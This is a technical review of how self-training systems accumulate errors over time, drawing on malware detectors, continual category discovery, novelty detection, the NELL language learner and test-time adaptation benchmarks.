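ADAPT updated its model without new human labels, but the researchers needed labels to choose its settings. On the Android datasets, they trained the first model on a year of labelled apps and used labels from the following six months to choose thresholds and other settings. They gave every competing method the same number of tuning trials. On EMBER, they reused the settings from BODMAS, and none of the four competing self-training methods matched the unchanged XGBoost model.

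### Keeping the original labels

Alam and colleagues also tested the case where the original training data are no longer available, for example for privacy reasons. In this version, only the initial training used true labels, and every monthly update used pseudo-labels alone.

On Drebin, XGBoost trained without the original data scored 11.3 points higher than the unchanged model in the first year, less than two points behind standard ADAPT. On APIGraph, the version without original data scored only 0.8 points higher than the unchanged model over the first 18 months. Over the full five and a half years of testing, it averaged 61.2, compared with 66.5 for the model that never updated and 73.2 for standard ADAPT.

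An 18-month trial on APIGraph would therefore have suggested that the original data were helpful but not necessary. Over the longer period, removing them turned a gain into a loss. This fits the earlier recursion, in which systems with similar early errors ended with very different ones, although the experiment does not measure the feedback factor.

MORPH also keeps its original labels and draws half of every training batch from them, but the researchers still saw slight self-poisoning towards the end of their Android test. Retained labels don't fully prevent forgetting either. ADAPT's final Drebin models did worse on the first year's apps than the models in service at the time, even though every update had included the original labelled data.

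### Calibration and separate thresholds

Confidence thresholds work well only if the model's confidence is well calibrated. Mixup, which trains the model on blends of two examples and their labels, counters overconfidence. If a blend is labeled 70:30, the loss is lowest when the model's output is also 70:30 and rises as the output moves closer to certainty. In ADAPT, training on altered copies of examples made XGBoost's confidence more accurate on APIGraph, and adding mixup improved it further.

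Alam and colleagues tested how much each component mattered by removing one at a time and measuring F1 over the first six test months of APIGraph.

| Version of ADAPT | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 83.6 | 86.7 | 85.2 |
| One fixed threshold for both classes | 80.8 | 86.4 | 81.2 |
| No altered copies | 82.3 | 85.6 | 84.8 |
| No mixup | 83.5 | 86.5 | 81.5 |

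Mixup was important for the neural network but made almost no difference to the random forest or XGBoost. Random forests cannot learn from fractional labels, so each blend took the label of whichever program contributed more to it. Removing any single component did little harm to XGBoost's performance, so no component alone explains its improvement.

The thresholds differ by class because malware and harmless programs change in different ways. Malware developers want their programs to look harmless, while developers of harmless apps have no comparable reason to imitate malware. *Trident* (2026) describes malware developers who submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner detects them. A low-confidence "malware" prediction is therefore more likely to be right than a low-confidence "harmless" one, and it may also identify the changed malware that is most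 useful for training the model.

On APIGraph, the best base thresholds were 0.96 to 0.98 for harmless apps, but only 0.63 to 0.70 for malware. MORPH also accepts less confident predictions for malware than for harmless apps. It draws pseudo-labelled malware at random from all predictions above 0.6, then adds an equal number of the apps it classifies as harmless with the highest confidence.

Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, give another reason for separate thresholds. Harmless programs usually outnumber malware, so a single threshold tends to accept mostly harmless examples. Training on them worsens the imbalance and can reduce detection of rare malware.

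A low malware threshold can lead to more false alarms. With ADAPT, the share of malware that XGBoost missed on APIGraph fell from 42.7% to 22.2%, but the share of harmless apps it flagged rose from 0.97% to 2.26%. Because the test set contained almost 13 harmless apps for every malicious one, the share of flagged apps that were harmless would rise from roughly 18% to 27%. Harmless apps also made up a growing share of the apps ADAPT pseudo-labeled as malware, especially after four years.

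### Speed of change and new families

The theory by Kumar and colleagues bounds the error after each update if the data move only a short distance. Alam and colleagues extended it by letting malware and harmless programs move at different speeds. In their version, the part of the bound that comes from earlier errors is

q_m · [2 / (1 − ρ_m R)] · L_m + q_b · [2 / (1 − ρ_b R)] · L_b

Here, m stands for malware and b for benign programs. For each class, q is its share of the data, ρ is the distance it moves between updates, and L is the old model's loss. As before, 1/R is the target margin around the decision boundary. The old loss is multiplied by about 2.2 for benign programs if they move a tenth of that margin, and by 5 for malware if it moves six tenths.

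Stricter thresholds lower the old losses by removing doubtful programs, but they leave fewer examples to learn from, which increases the sampling error. The bound also covers only programs that pass the thresholds, not malware that the system left unlabelled.

Slow average change can hide a sudden change within one family of malware. The MORPH experiments illustrate why the number of examples matters. EMBER contains about a hundred times as much new malware per month as the Android data, so even a new family may include some variants that the model correctly calls malicious, and later training can learn from these. In the Android data, only 45 of the 122 training families had five or more samples, so a model is likely to miss every member of a new family.

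Alam and colleagues conclude in the MORPH paper that a system may need human labels to adapt to a very different malware family, because self-training requires correct pseudo-labels for at least some of the family's members. When they trained a detector on only five EMBER families, self-training raised its F1 by up to 36.6%. Most of the families it later encountered were new, but "malware" was still a correct label for their members. The gain came with more false alarms in later months.

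Naming the malware family is harder. One ADAPT experiment used XGBoost to sort programs from EMBER into ten malware families and a harmless class. ADAPT raised XGBoost's F1 from 62.4 to 65.2, while the adaptive random forest scored 11.0. A further test added programs from families missing from training. The ADAPT model called 7% to 10% of these harmless and assigned the rest to the wrong family, since it had no label for a new one. Its confidence separated known from unknown families with a score of about 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. Self-training improved the classifier but did not make it reliable at detecting new families.

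### Newer methods

In *LFreeDA*, Li and Bertino (2025) tried to avoid repeated self-training by training a new model each month on the original labelled programs and the latest unlabelled ones. The training favoured features that looked the same in both sets but still separated malware from harmless programs, so the unlabelled programs helped shape the model that labelled them.

The system then applied two filters. It kept a program only if the confidence in its predicted label was at least 0.95 and the program was not an outlier among others with that label. The second filter can catch mislabelled programs that pass the first, because they may still differ from the other programs with the same label. The best filter kept 61% of the programs and raised the accuracy of their pseudo-labels from 79.8% to 88.2%. A separate classifier learned from these labels and the original ones. The next month's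 model started from scratch, so one month's wrong labels could not carry over directly.

Li and Bertino tested LFreeDA on Windows malware from 2024. In each month after the first, 27% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before. LFreeDA averaged 82% accuracy, 7.6 to 12.6 points above models without updates and no more than four points below models updated with true labels. But the harmless programs had no dates, and Li and Bertino assumed they changed little. The test therefore measured adaptation to changing malware more than to changing software in general.

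The method did much worse when it had to distinguish among seven malware families and harmless programs, reaching only 52.9%. Even after filtering, 23% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. Three families had fewer than 60 unlabelled training examples each, and accuracy was clearly better for classes with at least 244. All seven families were already in the labelled data, because LFreeDA assumes that no new classes appear. Li and Bertino note that unknown classes would also make it harder to estimate whether each known class has enough examples.

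Two papers from 2026 combine unlabelled data with some human labelling. Minnei and colleagues have experts label selected programs, retrain the detector and only then let it assign pseudo-labels. The order matters because early errors can otherwise spread through later updates. On Windows and Android data, such combinations performed as well as full labelling with up to 90% less manual work.

Amalapuram and colleagues pair each unlabelled program with a suitable labelled one and train the detector to represent the two alike, instead of assigning pseudo-labels. Their system waits for a fixed period before adding new samples to its replay store, so that unreliable labels have time to settle and replay doesn't preserve errors. They report that in tests with 10% to 80% of labels wrong, this delay reduced the spread of errors and made learning more stable. Fully automatic updating remains the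 exception in malware detection. *Trident* describes regular expert labelling of selected samples as the predominant way to keep detectors current.

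## Can a system keep discovering new classes without piling up errors?

Systems have so far managed this only under favourable conditions. In most of the malware tests, a new program still fitted one of two existing labels. Category discovery is riskier because the system must group unlabelled inputs into classes it has no names for, then treat those groups as known when the next batch arrives. On three standard image collections, the strongest recent method ended within three to seven percentage points of a classifier trained on correct labels, but it had hundreds of examples of each new class and was given the number of new classes. It did much worse on a collection with few examples per class, and usually lost accuracy when it had to estimate the number of classes.

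### From one batch to many rounds

Research began with an easier problem called novel class discovery. A model learns from labelled images of known classes, then receives unlabelled images that all belong to new classes, so it cannot confuse the two. In generalized category discovery, the unlabelled images include both known and new classes, and the model must recognise the known ones and cluster the rest. In both problems, the model learns from unlabelled data only once.

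Continual generalized category discovery repeats the mixed task over many rounds. *Happy* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) set up a demanding version that several later papers adopted. On CIFAR-100, the model first trains on labelled images of 50 of the 100 classes. It then receives five unlabelled batches, each with 400 images of each of ten new classes and 25 images of each class seen before. It cannot keep images from earlier batches. Classes found in one round count as old in the next, so if the model merges foxes with wolves in round 1, it starts round 2 with the merged group as a known class.

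*Learning through Creation* (2026) describes another variant, on-the-fly category discovery, in which the model must classify unlabelled inputs one at a time as they arrive. The model trains only on the labelled known classes, so its discoveries do not feed back into its training.

### Two biases and the Happy method

When Ma and colleagues used self-training alone, the model classified only 2% of new-class images correctly, averaged over the five rounds. It had learned the old classes from true labels and the new ones from its own predictions, so it was far more confident about the old ones and assigned new-class images to them. Ma and colleagues call this prediction bias.

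Their method, also named Happy, counters it in two steps. It first clusters the batch with K-means, asking for as many clusters as there are old and new classes together. The cluster centres least similar to any old class become the starting points for the new classes. During training, Happy then averages the model's predicted probabilities over a group of images and adds up the share going to old classes, p_old, and to new ones, p_new. It adds this term to the training loss:

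p_old log p_old + p_new log p_new

The term is smallest when the old and new classes each receive half the probability, so it penalises a model that assigns nearly all of it to old classes. Similar terms spread the probability among the classes within each group. Without these terms, the model assigned 63% of new-class test images to old classes after the first round on CIFAR-100, compared with 10% with them.

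The even split doesn't match the data, since new classes supply 4,000 of the 5,250 images (76%) in the first batch. But when Ma and colleagues used the true proportion instead, accuracy fell because the model assigned more images to new classes than belonged there. They did not test a stream in which new classes are rare, where a push towards an even split could cause the model to misclassify many familiar inputs as new.

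The second problem, hardness bias, appeared once the model had begun to learn new classes. Some classes resemble others closely, and the model did much worse on them. Happy stores a prototype for each old class, which is the average of its feature vectors. In later rounds it generates artificial feature vectors around the prototypes and trains the classifier to label them correctly, which gives it a form of replay without stored images. It generates more of them for hard classes, where the hardness of class i is the average similarity between its prototype μᵢ and the others:

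hᵢ = average of cos(μᵢ, μⱼ) over all other old classes j

Sampling by hardness raised accuracy on the hardest of the 50 original classes from 65.1% to 70.2% after five rounds. Happy also keeps the network's features close to those from the previous round, so old prototypes stay usable. Together, prototype replay and this constraint raised average accuracy on new classes from 16% to 51%. Ma and colleagues explain that a model that retains its general features also clusters new images better.

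However, the prototypes of discovered classes come from the model's own predictions. If the model wrongly assigns many images to a discovered class, they pull the class's prototype towards them, and the model rehearses the distorted prototype in later rounds.

### One Gaussian per class

Dai and Chauhan (2025), in *Continual Generalized Category Discovery*, change less of the model in each round. Their method, VB-CGCD, fine-tunes a pretrained image network on the labelled classes and then freezes it, so the features cannot shift later. It describes each class k by a Gaussian distribution with a mean μₖ and a covariance Σₖ, which records how widely the class spreads and which features vary together. An image with features u goes to the class with the smallest value of

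dₖ² = (u − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (u − μₖ)

This is the squared distance from the class centre, measured relative to the spread of the class. Each round has four steps:

1. K-means groups the unlabelled images and gives them provisional labels.
2. The system fits a provisional Gaussian to each new group.
3. It compares every image with these and with the stored Gaussians of old classes, and relabels it with the nearest class.
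4. It fits the Gaussians again to the relabelled images, stopping early if a new class spreads too far.

Relabelling corrects some errors before the system learns from them, because an old-class image that K-means put in a new group usually still lies closer to the Gaussian stored for its old class. It works less well for classes discovered in earlier rounds, since their stored Gaussians also came from pseudo-labels.

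The early stop is meant to keep old-class images out of the new classes. The fitting procedure starts each new class from a standard Gaussian and adjusts it gradually, giving little influence to images that fit badly. As fitting continues, the covariance grows. At first the system gets better at the new classes without losing accuracy on the old ones. Later, it starts assigning old-class images to the new classes, and eventually overall accuracy falls.

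For example, suppose that, along one dimension, an image lies 3 units from the centre of an old class and 4 from the centre of a new one. If both classes have a standard deviation of 1, the system assigns the image to the old class. If the new class's standard deviation grows to 2, the image is only 2 standard deviations from that class's centre, so the system assigns it to the new class, although neither centre has moved.

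VB-CGCD stops fitting when the determinant of a new class's covariance, a measure of its overall spread, reaches the average for old classes. On CIFAR-100, removing this rule raised average new-class accuracy from 79.1% to 81.6% but more than doubled the loss of accuracy on the original classes, from 6.9 to 15.8 points. Removing the relabelling step lowered final accuracy by only one point, so most of the protection for old classes came from limiting how far new ones could spread.

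### How much accuracy wrong labels cost

Dai and Chauhan ran both methods on CIFAR-100, first with 50 labelled classes and five rounds, then with ten labelled classes and nine rounds. The last two columns of the table follow from their figures for overall accuracy and forgetting, since every class has the same number of test images.

| Labelled classes at the start | Method | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Labelled classes at the end | Discovered classes at the end |
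|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Happy | 90.1% | 60.8% | 78.0% | 43.5% |
| 50 | VB-CGCD | 91.7% | 81.2% | 84.7% | 77.7% |
| 10 | Happy | 98.1% | 36.2% | 61.2% | 33.4% |
| 10 | VB-CGCD | 98.9% | 74.7% | 80.6% | 74.1% |

The five-round result for Happy is close to the fall from 90.4% to 60.0% that Ma and colleagues reported themselves. At the end, most of its errors were in classes it had discovered rather than classes it had learned from true labels.

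Part of every fall in accuracy would happen even if people labelled everything, because choosing among 100 classes is harder than choosing among 50 or ten. Dai and Chauhan's classifier reached 85.7% when it learned all 100 classes from true labels. About six of the 10.5 points that VB-CGCD lost over five rounds therefore reflect the larger number of classes. The other 4.5 come from wrong labels and from learning in rounds. Happy ended about 25 points below the same 85.7%, although this comparison is rough because Happy trains its network differently.

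Dai and Chauhan also tried to separate the effect of wrong labels from that of ordinary forgetting. They divided the classes into two parts and trained on each in turn with true labels, which removes label errors but still requires the model to learn in stages. Accuracy on the original classes fell by 5.1 points, compared with 6.9 for VB-CGCD and 12.1 for Happy. New-class accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 79.1% and 55.8%. Wrong labels therefore seem to have lowered VB-CGCD's accuracy by about two points on the original classes and less than five on the new ones. Some of that difference may come from learning in five rounds rather than two.

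*Unsupervised Incremental Learning Using Confidence-Based Pseudo-Labels* (Rakotoarivony, 2025) compares human labels with pseudo-labels from K-means more directly, by running four existing continual-learning methods with each. Each unlabelled batch contained only new classes, and the system could store some earlier images. Pseudo-labels lowered final accuracy by about ten points on average, but the drop depended heavily on how many labelled classes the model was first trained on. With FOSTER, the most accurate of the four methods, the drop on CIFAR-100 was 3.3 points after training on 50 labelled classes and 18.1 points after training on ten. A network that has learned to separate more classes is more likely to have features that separate new ones.

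The methods differed more over longer sequences. When classes arrived five at a time, up to a total of 100, two earlier discovery methods ended with 2.3% and 3.9% accuracy. Rakotoarivony's pseudo-labels, combined with one of the continual-learning methods, gave 38.5%.

### Few examples per class

VB-CGCD was much weaker on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species with about 25 training images for each new species. Its accuracy fell from 85.7% to 66.4%, 14 points below the 80.5% it reached when given every label. Its accuracy on new species averaged 56.5%, compared with 79.7% in the two-stage test with true labels.

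Relabelling separated old from new images with about 95% accuracy on the other three collections but only about 65% on the birds. That is poor, since by the fifth round 900 of the 1,400 images in a batch belong to old species, and calling every image old would be right 64% of the time. VB-CGCD describes each image with 384 numbers, and 25 images give little information about how so many features vary together. Dai and Chauhan list estimating covariances from small samples as an open problem. This problem matters for deployed systems because new classes often start small. The malware classifier described earlier, for example, creates a new family from as few as ten files.

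The bird results also show why low forgetting can mislead: a system that hardly changes will score well on old classes. Happy lost 3.2 points on the original species, less than the 5.1 lost in the two-stage test with true labels. But it classified new species correctly only 35% of the time, and Dai and Chauhan conclude that it forgot little because it had learned too little.

### Revising or postponing decisions

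VB-CGCD corrects labels within a round but cannot recluster images from earlier rounds. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) make that possible in *Exploring the Tradeoff Between Diversity and Discrimination for Continuous Category Discovery* by storing the feature vectors of inputs that their system judged to be new. The feature extractor is frozen, so old and recent vectors remain comparable. The system reclusters the whole pool every round. Two groups that it wrongly separated in round 1 can therefore merge in round 3, and later rounds have more examples of each class.

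On the birds, average new-class accuracy was 33.3% with this joint discovery and 23.1% without it, although the version without it also lacked a step that refines the clusters. The pool took up only about two megabytes. Even with joint discovery, new-class accuracy fell from 36.6% in the first round to 28.0% in the third. Reclustering can fix wrong groupings in the pool, but the pool leaves out any new input that the system mistook for an old class.

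Revising the pseudo-labels also helps within a round. Rakotoarivony recomputed them after every ten passes through the data, as the network's features changed. In one test this gave a final accuracy of 33.5%, compared with 29.9% from computing them only once.

Another approach is to delay the decision. Xiong, Lai and Wang (2026), in *Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery*, argue that early wrong assignments can compound because the system cannot return to earlier data. Their system looks for two signs of doubt: a small gap between the two most likely classes, and disagreement between two versions of the network. It measures the gap as

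D = (p₁ − p₂) / p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities. An image with a probability of 0.40 for fox and 0.38 for wolf has a gap of about 0.05, well below the threshold of 0.15. The system gives such an image a temporary "virtual" category. Training then moves it away from clearly wrong classes, such as trucks, without pulling it towards either fox or wolf.

The gains were small. Adding the method to Happy raised final accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 60.0% to 61.3% after five rounds, and from 52.9% to 54.9% after ten. Virtual categories alone improved average accuracy by one point on CIFAR-100 and not at all on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The rest of the gain came from combining them with a component that trains the network to give similar images similar features. Xiong and colleagues did not compare their method with VB-CGCD, which had ended about 20 points higher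 on the same division of CIFAR-100.

In *GOAL*, Han, Ding and colleagues (2026) try to keep classes from shifting in feature space by reserving a fixed direction for every class before discovery starts, with equal angles between all the directions. In each round, their system selects a fixed share of the inputs, those with the most confident predictions, and trains the network to align them with unused directions. Later learning cannot move the directions assigned to old classes, but the number of directions must be known in advance.

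GOAL ended at 61.5% on CIFAR-100, with 79.2% on what Han and colleagues call old classes and 43.8% on new ones. These figures match the overall score only if "new" covers all 50 discovered classes. Ma and colleagues count only the ten from the latest round, so the two papers' new-class scores are not directly comparable. Happy, measured the same way as GOAL, scored 78.0% on old classes and 43.5% on new ones in Dai and Chauhan's run, so fixing the directions did little for the discovered classes on CIFAR-100.

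### What the tests assume

Most of these results depend on knowing how many new classes each batch contains. Dai and Chauhan also tested VB-CGCD with that number estimated from the silhouette score, which compares each input's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. Final accuracy fell from 81.2% to 73.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 66.4% to 54.4% on the birds, with only 25.6% for the newest species. Accuracy on Tiny ImageNet did not fall.

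Jiang and colleagues estimate the number of new classes as part of their method. Their estimate for the birds was close, averaging 65 new species by the third round when there were 60. But for photographs of indoor scenes, they estimated about 17 new classes in the first round when there were seven. Estimating too many classes splits real ones, estimating too few merges them, and later rounds build on either mistake.

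The rounds are also unusually regular. Each brings the same number of new classes, with many more images of each new class than of each old one. When Dai and Chauhan spread the same CIFAR-100 classes over ten rounds instead of five, VB-CGCD's final accuracy fell only two points, to 79.3%. But new images still made up a large part of every batch. If a system correctly sorted 95% of old images and 95% of new ones, fewer than 2% of the images it treated as new in the first CIFAR-100 batch would be old. The figure was 51% in the earlier base-rate example, where new inputs were much rarer.

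The "new" classes may not be new to the network, because pretraining may have included images of them. Both Happy and VB-CGCD start from DINO, a network that learned general visual features from a large set of unlabelled photographs. Dai and Chauhan found that a newer version of DINO improved results on the other collections but not on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet. They suggest that pretraining had already made good use of those images. If so, the classes were new only in that the system had no labels for them.

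Rakotoarivony trained most networks from scratch because of this possible overlap. Without pretraining, the best result on CIFAR-100 with 50 labelled classes was 55.1%, far below VB-CGCD's 81.2%, though the network was also much smaller. When Rakotoarivony added pretraining for collections of cars, aircraft and pets, final accuracy fell by two to five points, perhaps because the features became too general to capture fine differences.

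Finally, the lack of names for clusters affects the scores. To score Happy, Ma and colleagues match the model's classes to the true ones in whichever way gives the highest accuracy. This requires true labels, which a deployed system does not have, and it can hide serious errors. In Rakotoarivony's example, a model for self-driving cars calls every green light a stop sign and every stop sign a green light. The matching swaps the two names, so the model scores 100% even though a car acting on its labels would stop at green lights. Rakotoarivony instead fixed each match when a class first appeared. This lowered final accuracy by at most 2.1 points, so the flaw had little effect on the scores in those tests.

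Jiang and colleagues reduce part of this problem by adjusting how readily clusters merge until known classes come out at the right level of detail. New classes should then be about as broad as the known ones. The adjustment doesn't show whether a cluster represents a species, a common pose or a type of background, so a person still has to decide whether it should become a class. Ma and colleagues add that bias learned with the original classes can reappear in those discovered later, and they recommend scrutinising both.

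## How do the categories and the novelty detector drift over many rounds?

Each time a system trains on inputs it flagged and labelled itself, the boundaries of its classes can move, and so can the boundary between known and novel inputs. In long tests, these shifts have made many self-updating models less accurate than a copy that never updated. Some improved at first, so shorter tests missed the problem.

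### Two kinds of drift

Concept drift is a change in the world, such as new malware techniques, that makes a trained model's inputs or correct answers differ from its training data. Self-induced drift is a change in a model's categories or behaviour caused by its own updates. If a classifier keeps labelling foxes as dogs and training on those labels, its "dog" class widens even if the same animals keep appearing on camera.

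Suppose a system flags 5% of inputs as novel in its first month and 2% in its twelfth. Fewer new things may be arriving, or the detector may now accept more of them as known. Engineers can't tell which from the flag rate alone, so they need correct labels for recent inputs.

With those labels, engineers can compare the updated model with a frozen copy of the original. Suppose both started at 90% accuracy, and a year later the frozen copy scores 80% on newly labelled inputs while the updated model scores 70%. Concept drift caused ten points of the updated model's drop, and the updates caused the other ten. Without labels, engineers can measure how often the two models disagree but can't tell which is more accurate. The updated model could be the better one, as it was in most of the ADAPT malware tests.

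### How the detector changes

A hypothetical detector describes each input by one number and accepts it as known if it lies within 1 of any earlier known example. The known examples run from 0 to 10. If inputs arrive at 10.8, 11.6 and 12.4, in that order, the detector accepts all three, because each one extends the known range for the next. If 12.4 had arrived first, the detector would have flagged it. Whether an input counts as novel therefore depends on which inputs the system has already accepted, and so on the order in which they arrive.

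In *incDFM* (2022), Rios, Ahuja and colleagues measured how much a detector's own mistakes affect its later flags. Like the later COUQ, their method uses reconstruction error to measure distance from known classes. It selects new images over several passes, taking only the highest-confidence ones each time. Each round mixed unlabelled images of old classes with images of one new class. The researchers updated each detector either on the images it had flagged or on the images that were truly new. The table gives the average detection score, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. DFM is the same method with a single pass, and the last two detectors use the classifier's output probabilities.

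| Detector | CIFAR-10, own flags | CIFAR-10, true new images | CIFAR-100, own flags | CIFAR-100, true new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| incDFM | 98.2 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 96.1 |
| DFM | 74.0 | 83.0 | 63.8 | 65.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 75.2 | 75.8 | 58.6 | 58.8 |
| Softmax | 66.6 | 73.8 | 45.7 | 67.2 |
| ODIN | 81.6 | 87.3 | 56.0 | 69.5 |

Softmax dropped more than 21 points on CIFAR-100 when it learned from images it had flagged as novel, and ended up worse than chance. Its novelty score comes from a classifier that trains on those images, so mislabelled ones damage both the classifier and the detector. incDFM barely dropped because it made few mistakes.

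That result depended on new classes arriving one at a time. In the later COUQ experiments, where most rounds introduced several, incDFM averaged 71.1 over five image collections and three networks, no better than its single-pass version, which averaged 71.3. Rios and colleagues explain that incDFM lumps all the new classes together, which makes them harder to model. COUQ models each new class separately and averaged 79.1 without human labels and 84.7 with people labelling 1.25% of the data. With the same labelling budget, three detectors based on classifier confidence averaged 57 to 58, falling to between 54 and 55 when they also trained on pseudo-labels.

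Repeated passes within each round also helped COUQ. With one of the three networks, it averaged 88.2, compared with 80.0 when it scored and labelled each batch only once. With true labels for every image it judged confidently new, it averaged 90.4. Most of that 2.2-point gain came from CIFAR-100, where the true labels raised the score from 81.6 to 90.3. On the other four collections, the difference was at most 1.5 points.

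These scores are averages over all rounds, so they don't show how performance changed between rounds. Rios and colleagues report that COUQ's detection did not degrade significantly as classes accumulated. However, they assumed in their tests that old classes keep the same appearance, so the results don't cover concept drift. They leave the problem of old classes changing while new ones arrive to future work.

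Aljundi and colleagues found that novelty detection declined as models learned more classes, even when the models were given true labels at every stage. In one test, a network learned 200 classes of small photographs, 20 at a time, with no protection against forgetting. By the last evaluation, a detector based on class probabilities scored 80 at distinguishing unseen classes from the most recently learned ones, but only 64 at distinguishing them from earlier ones. Two methods that limit forgetting raised the second score to 75 and 77 but lowered the first.

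A model can forget images, meaning that it gets them wrong after once classifying them correctly. On the same photographs, the probability-based detector could barely tell these forgotten images from images of classes the model had never seen. Even at the best possible threshold, its error was 40% to 50%, compared with 50% for guessing. A system that learns from its own flags could therefore relearn members of a half-forgotten class as a "new" class and end up with two labels for the same thing.

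### NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner

Such errors also build up outside image collections, as in NELL, a Carnegie Mellon University program that began reading web pages in January 2010. It collected facts, such as that Cubans are an ethnic group, and used them to learn how to find more. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes its first 67 days.

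NELL started with 123 categories and 55 relations, each with 10 to 15 examples. One component proposed candidate facts by learning phrases that surround members of a category, such as "mayor of X" for cities. Others used lists and tables on web pages, the wording of names, or rules for inferring one fact from another. NELL promoted a candidate to a belief if one component gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several components proposed it with less confidence. The components then retrained on the enlarged set of beliefs. In this version, NELL never withdrew a belief.

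NELL's phrase component calculated a candidate's probability as 1 − 0.5ᶜ, where c is the number of learned phrases that matched the candidate. Four matches gave 0.94, enough for promotion without support from any other component. But NELL learned these phrases from its existing beliefs, and the formula gave a phrase learned from a mistake the same weight as a good one.

Human judges checked 100 beliefs from each third of the run to estimate precision, the share of new beliefs that were correct. The last column is calculated from the other two.

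| Iterations | Beliefs promoted | Estimated precision | Wrong beliefs, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 32,700 |

Carlson and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. NELL found the easiest facts first, so later ones required more accurate methods, and it also trained on its own mistakes, which led it to make more. The experiment does not show how much each contributed.

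The baked goods category is an example of the second process. NELL had correctly classified cookies as baked goods. Web pages also use "cookies" for files that websites store on a computer, so the phrase component learned "X are enabled in" as a sign of a baked good and then proposed "persistent cookies". The wording component gave a high probability to any phrase ending in "cookies", so two components supported the error and NELL promoted it. Their agreement was weak evidence because both had learned from the same classification.

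Most of the 14 categories and relations that the judges examined separately stayed accurate. The scientist category, for example, was 96%, 100% and 100% accurate over the three periods. Card games was the least accurate of the 14, falling from 40% to 20% and then to zero as NELL absorbed phrases from casino spam such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". NELL promoted 584 card games in the first period and 2,472 in the last, when the category gained more beliefs than any of the other 13.

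During those 67 days, people did little more than approve or reject proposed inference rules, which took a few minutes after every ten iterations. Later versions of NELL could delete beliefs, and people could mark beliefs as wrong. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) reports 85,088 such corrections over the first 802 iterations, or about 2.4 a month for each category or relation. Most came from NELL's researchers in the first two years and from members of the public after that.

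Mitchell and colleagues then tested versions of NELL from 12 points between 2010 and 2016 by judging about 11,000 of their proposed facts by hand. Accuracy rose over the period. They left out facts on which people had given feedback, so the gain did not come only from removing marked errors. For versions up to November 2014, they also used the same snapshot of the web, so changes in the web cannot explain the improvement among those versions.

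It is harder to say how much of the gain came from human correction, because there was no comparison run without it and the researchers also gave NELL new kinds of learning task over the same years. Some errors also survived. For example, NELL still classified phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", as positions in sports teams with high confidence.

### Models that adapt while in use

Researchers have measured self-induced drift most directly in test-time adaptation, where a trained model updates itself on unlabelled inputs during use. The classes stay fixed, and the aim is to cope with changed conditions such as fog or a dusty camera lens. One widely used method, Tent, adjusts the model to make its predictions more confident.

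In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a stream of 7.5 million images to test such methods over long periods. Each image has two kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, and over the stream one fades in as the other fades out. The researchers chose the strengths so that a frozen model's accuracy stayed nearly constant as the distortions changed. If an adapting model becomes less accurate than the frozen one, its updates are therefore responsible.

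The table gives average accuracy at three levels of difficulty. CoTTA learns from an averaged copy of itself and restores a few original weights at every step. ETA trains only on confident and varied predictions, and EATA adds a penalty for moving far from the original weights. RDumb uses ETA's training objective but resets the whole model to its original state every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images.

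| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

RDumb differs from ETA mainly in its resets, which raised accuracy on the medium stream from 1.1% to 38.9%. ETA's failure had not appeared on an earlier benchmark a tenth as long, where it averaged 43.8%, compared with 18.0% for the frozen model and 46.5% for RDumb. EATA was the only state-of-the-art method that stayed above the frozen model in these tests, and it narrowly beat RDumb with some larger networks. With one vision transformer, however, EATA scored 38.5% on the medium stream, below the frozen model's 42.0% and RDumb's 50.2%.

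Resets work because they limit how long errors can build up, but they also discard anything useful the model has learned. In a system that discovers classes, a full reset would also delete the new classes.

Later work tries to keep more of the benefit. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when its predictions show signs of drift instead of on a fixed schedule, which raised accuracy on the medium stream by two to three points over RDumb. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reports lower error than RDumb on four datasets, at every reset frequency tried. *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2023) stores the average position and spread of each original class and keeps the adapting model's classes close to them. It found that self-training without this constraint was prone to confirmation bias when conditions had changed a lot.

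*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) tested a popular safeguard, a form of teacher-student training in which the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. After each step, the teacher keeps a share β of its old weights and takes the rest from the student, so the original model's share of the teacher after n steps is βⁿ. At the usual setting of β = 0.999, that share falls to 37% after 1,000 steps and below 1% after 5,000. Meanwhile, the student's errors keep entering the average, and as the teacher gets worse, so do the labels it gives the student.

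The experiments matched this account. With one training objective, a student with a moving teacher averaged 27.3% accuracy on a standard sequence of distorted images, compared with 18.0% for the frozen model. When the researchers repeated the sequence 20 times, the student's average fell to 7.9%. With a fixed teacher, whose labels did not deteriorate as the student adapted, the student averaged 28.8% on the single sequence and 31.3% over the 20 repetitions.

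Updating the teacher more slowly only delayed the problem. In one test, a teacher with β = 0.9999 did better than the fixed teacher over 20 repetitions but ended far below it over 100. The best setting therefore depends on how long the system will run, which its designers may not know.

### Scoring a system on its own labels

A system scored on labels it produced can look stable while its accuracy falls. If the labels come from the current model, its score is perfect whatever its true accuracy. If they come from the previous round, the score measures only how much the model has changed since then. Suppose each round turns 2% of all labels from right to wrong and changes no others. Each round's labels match 98% of the previous round's, but after ten rounds true accuracy has fallen from 90% to 70%.

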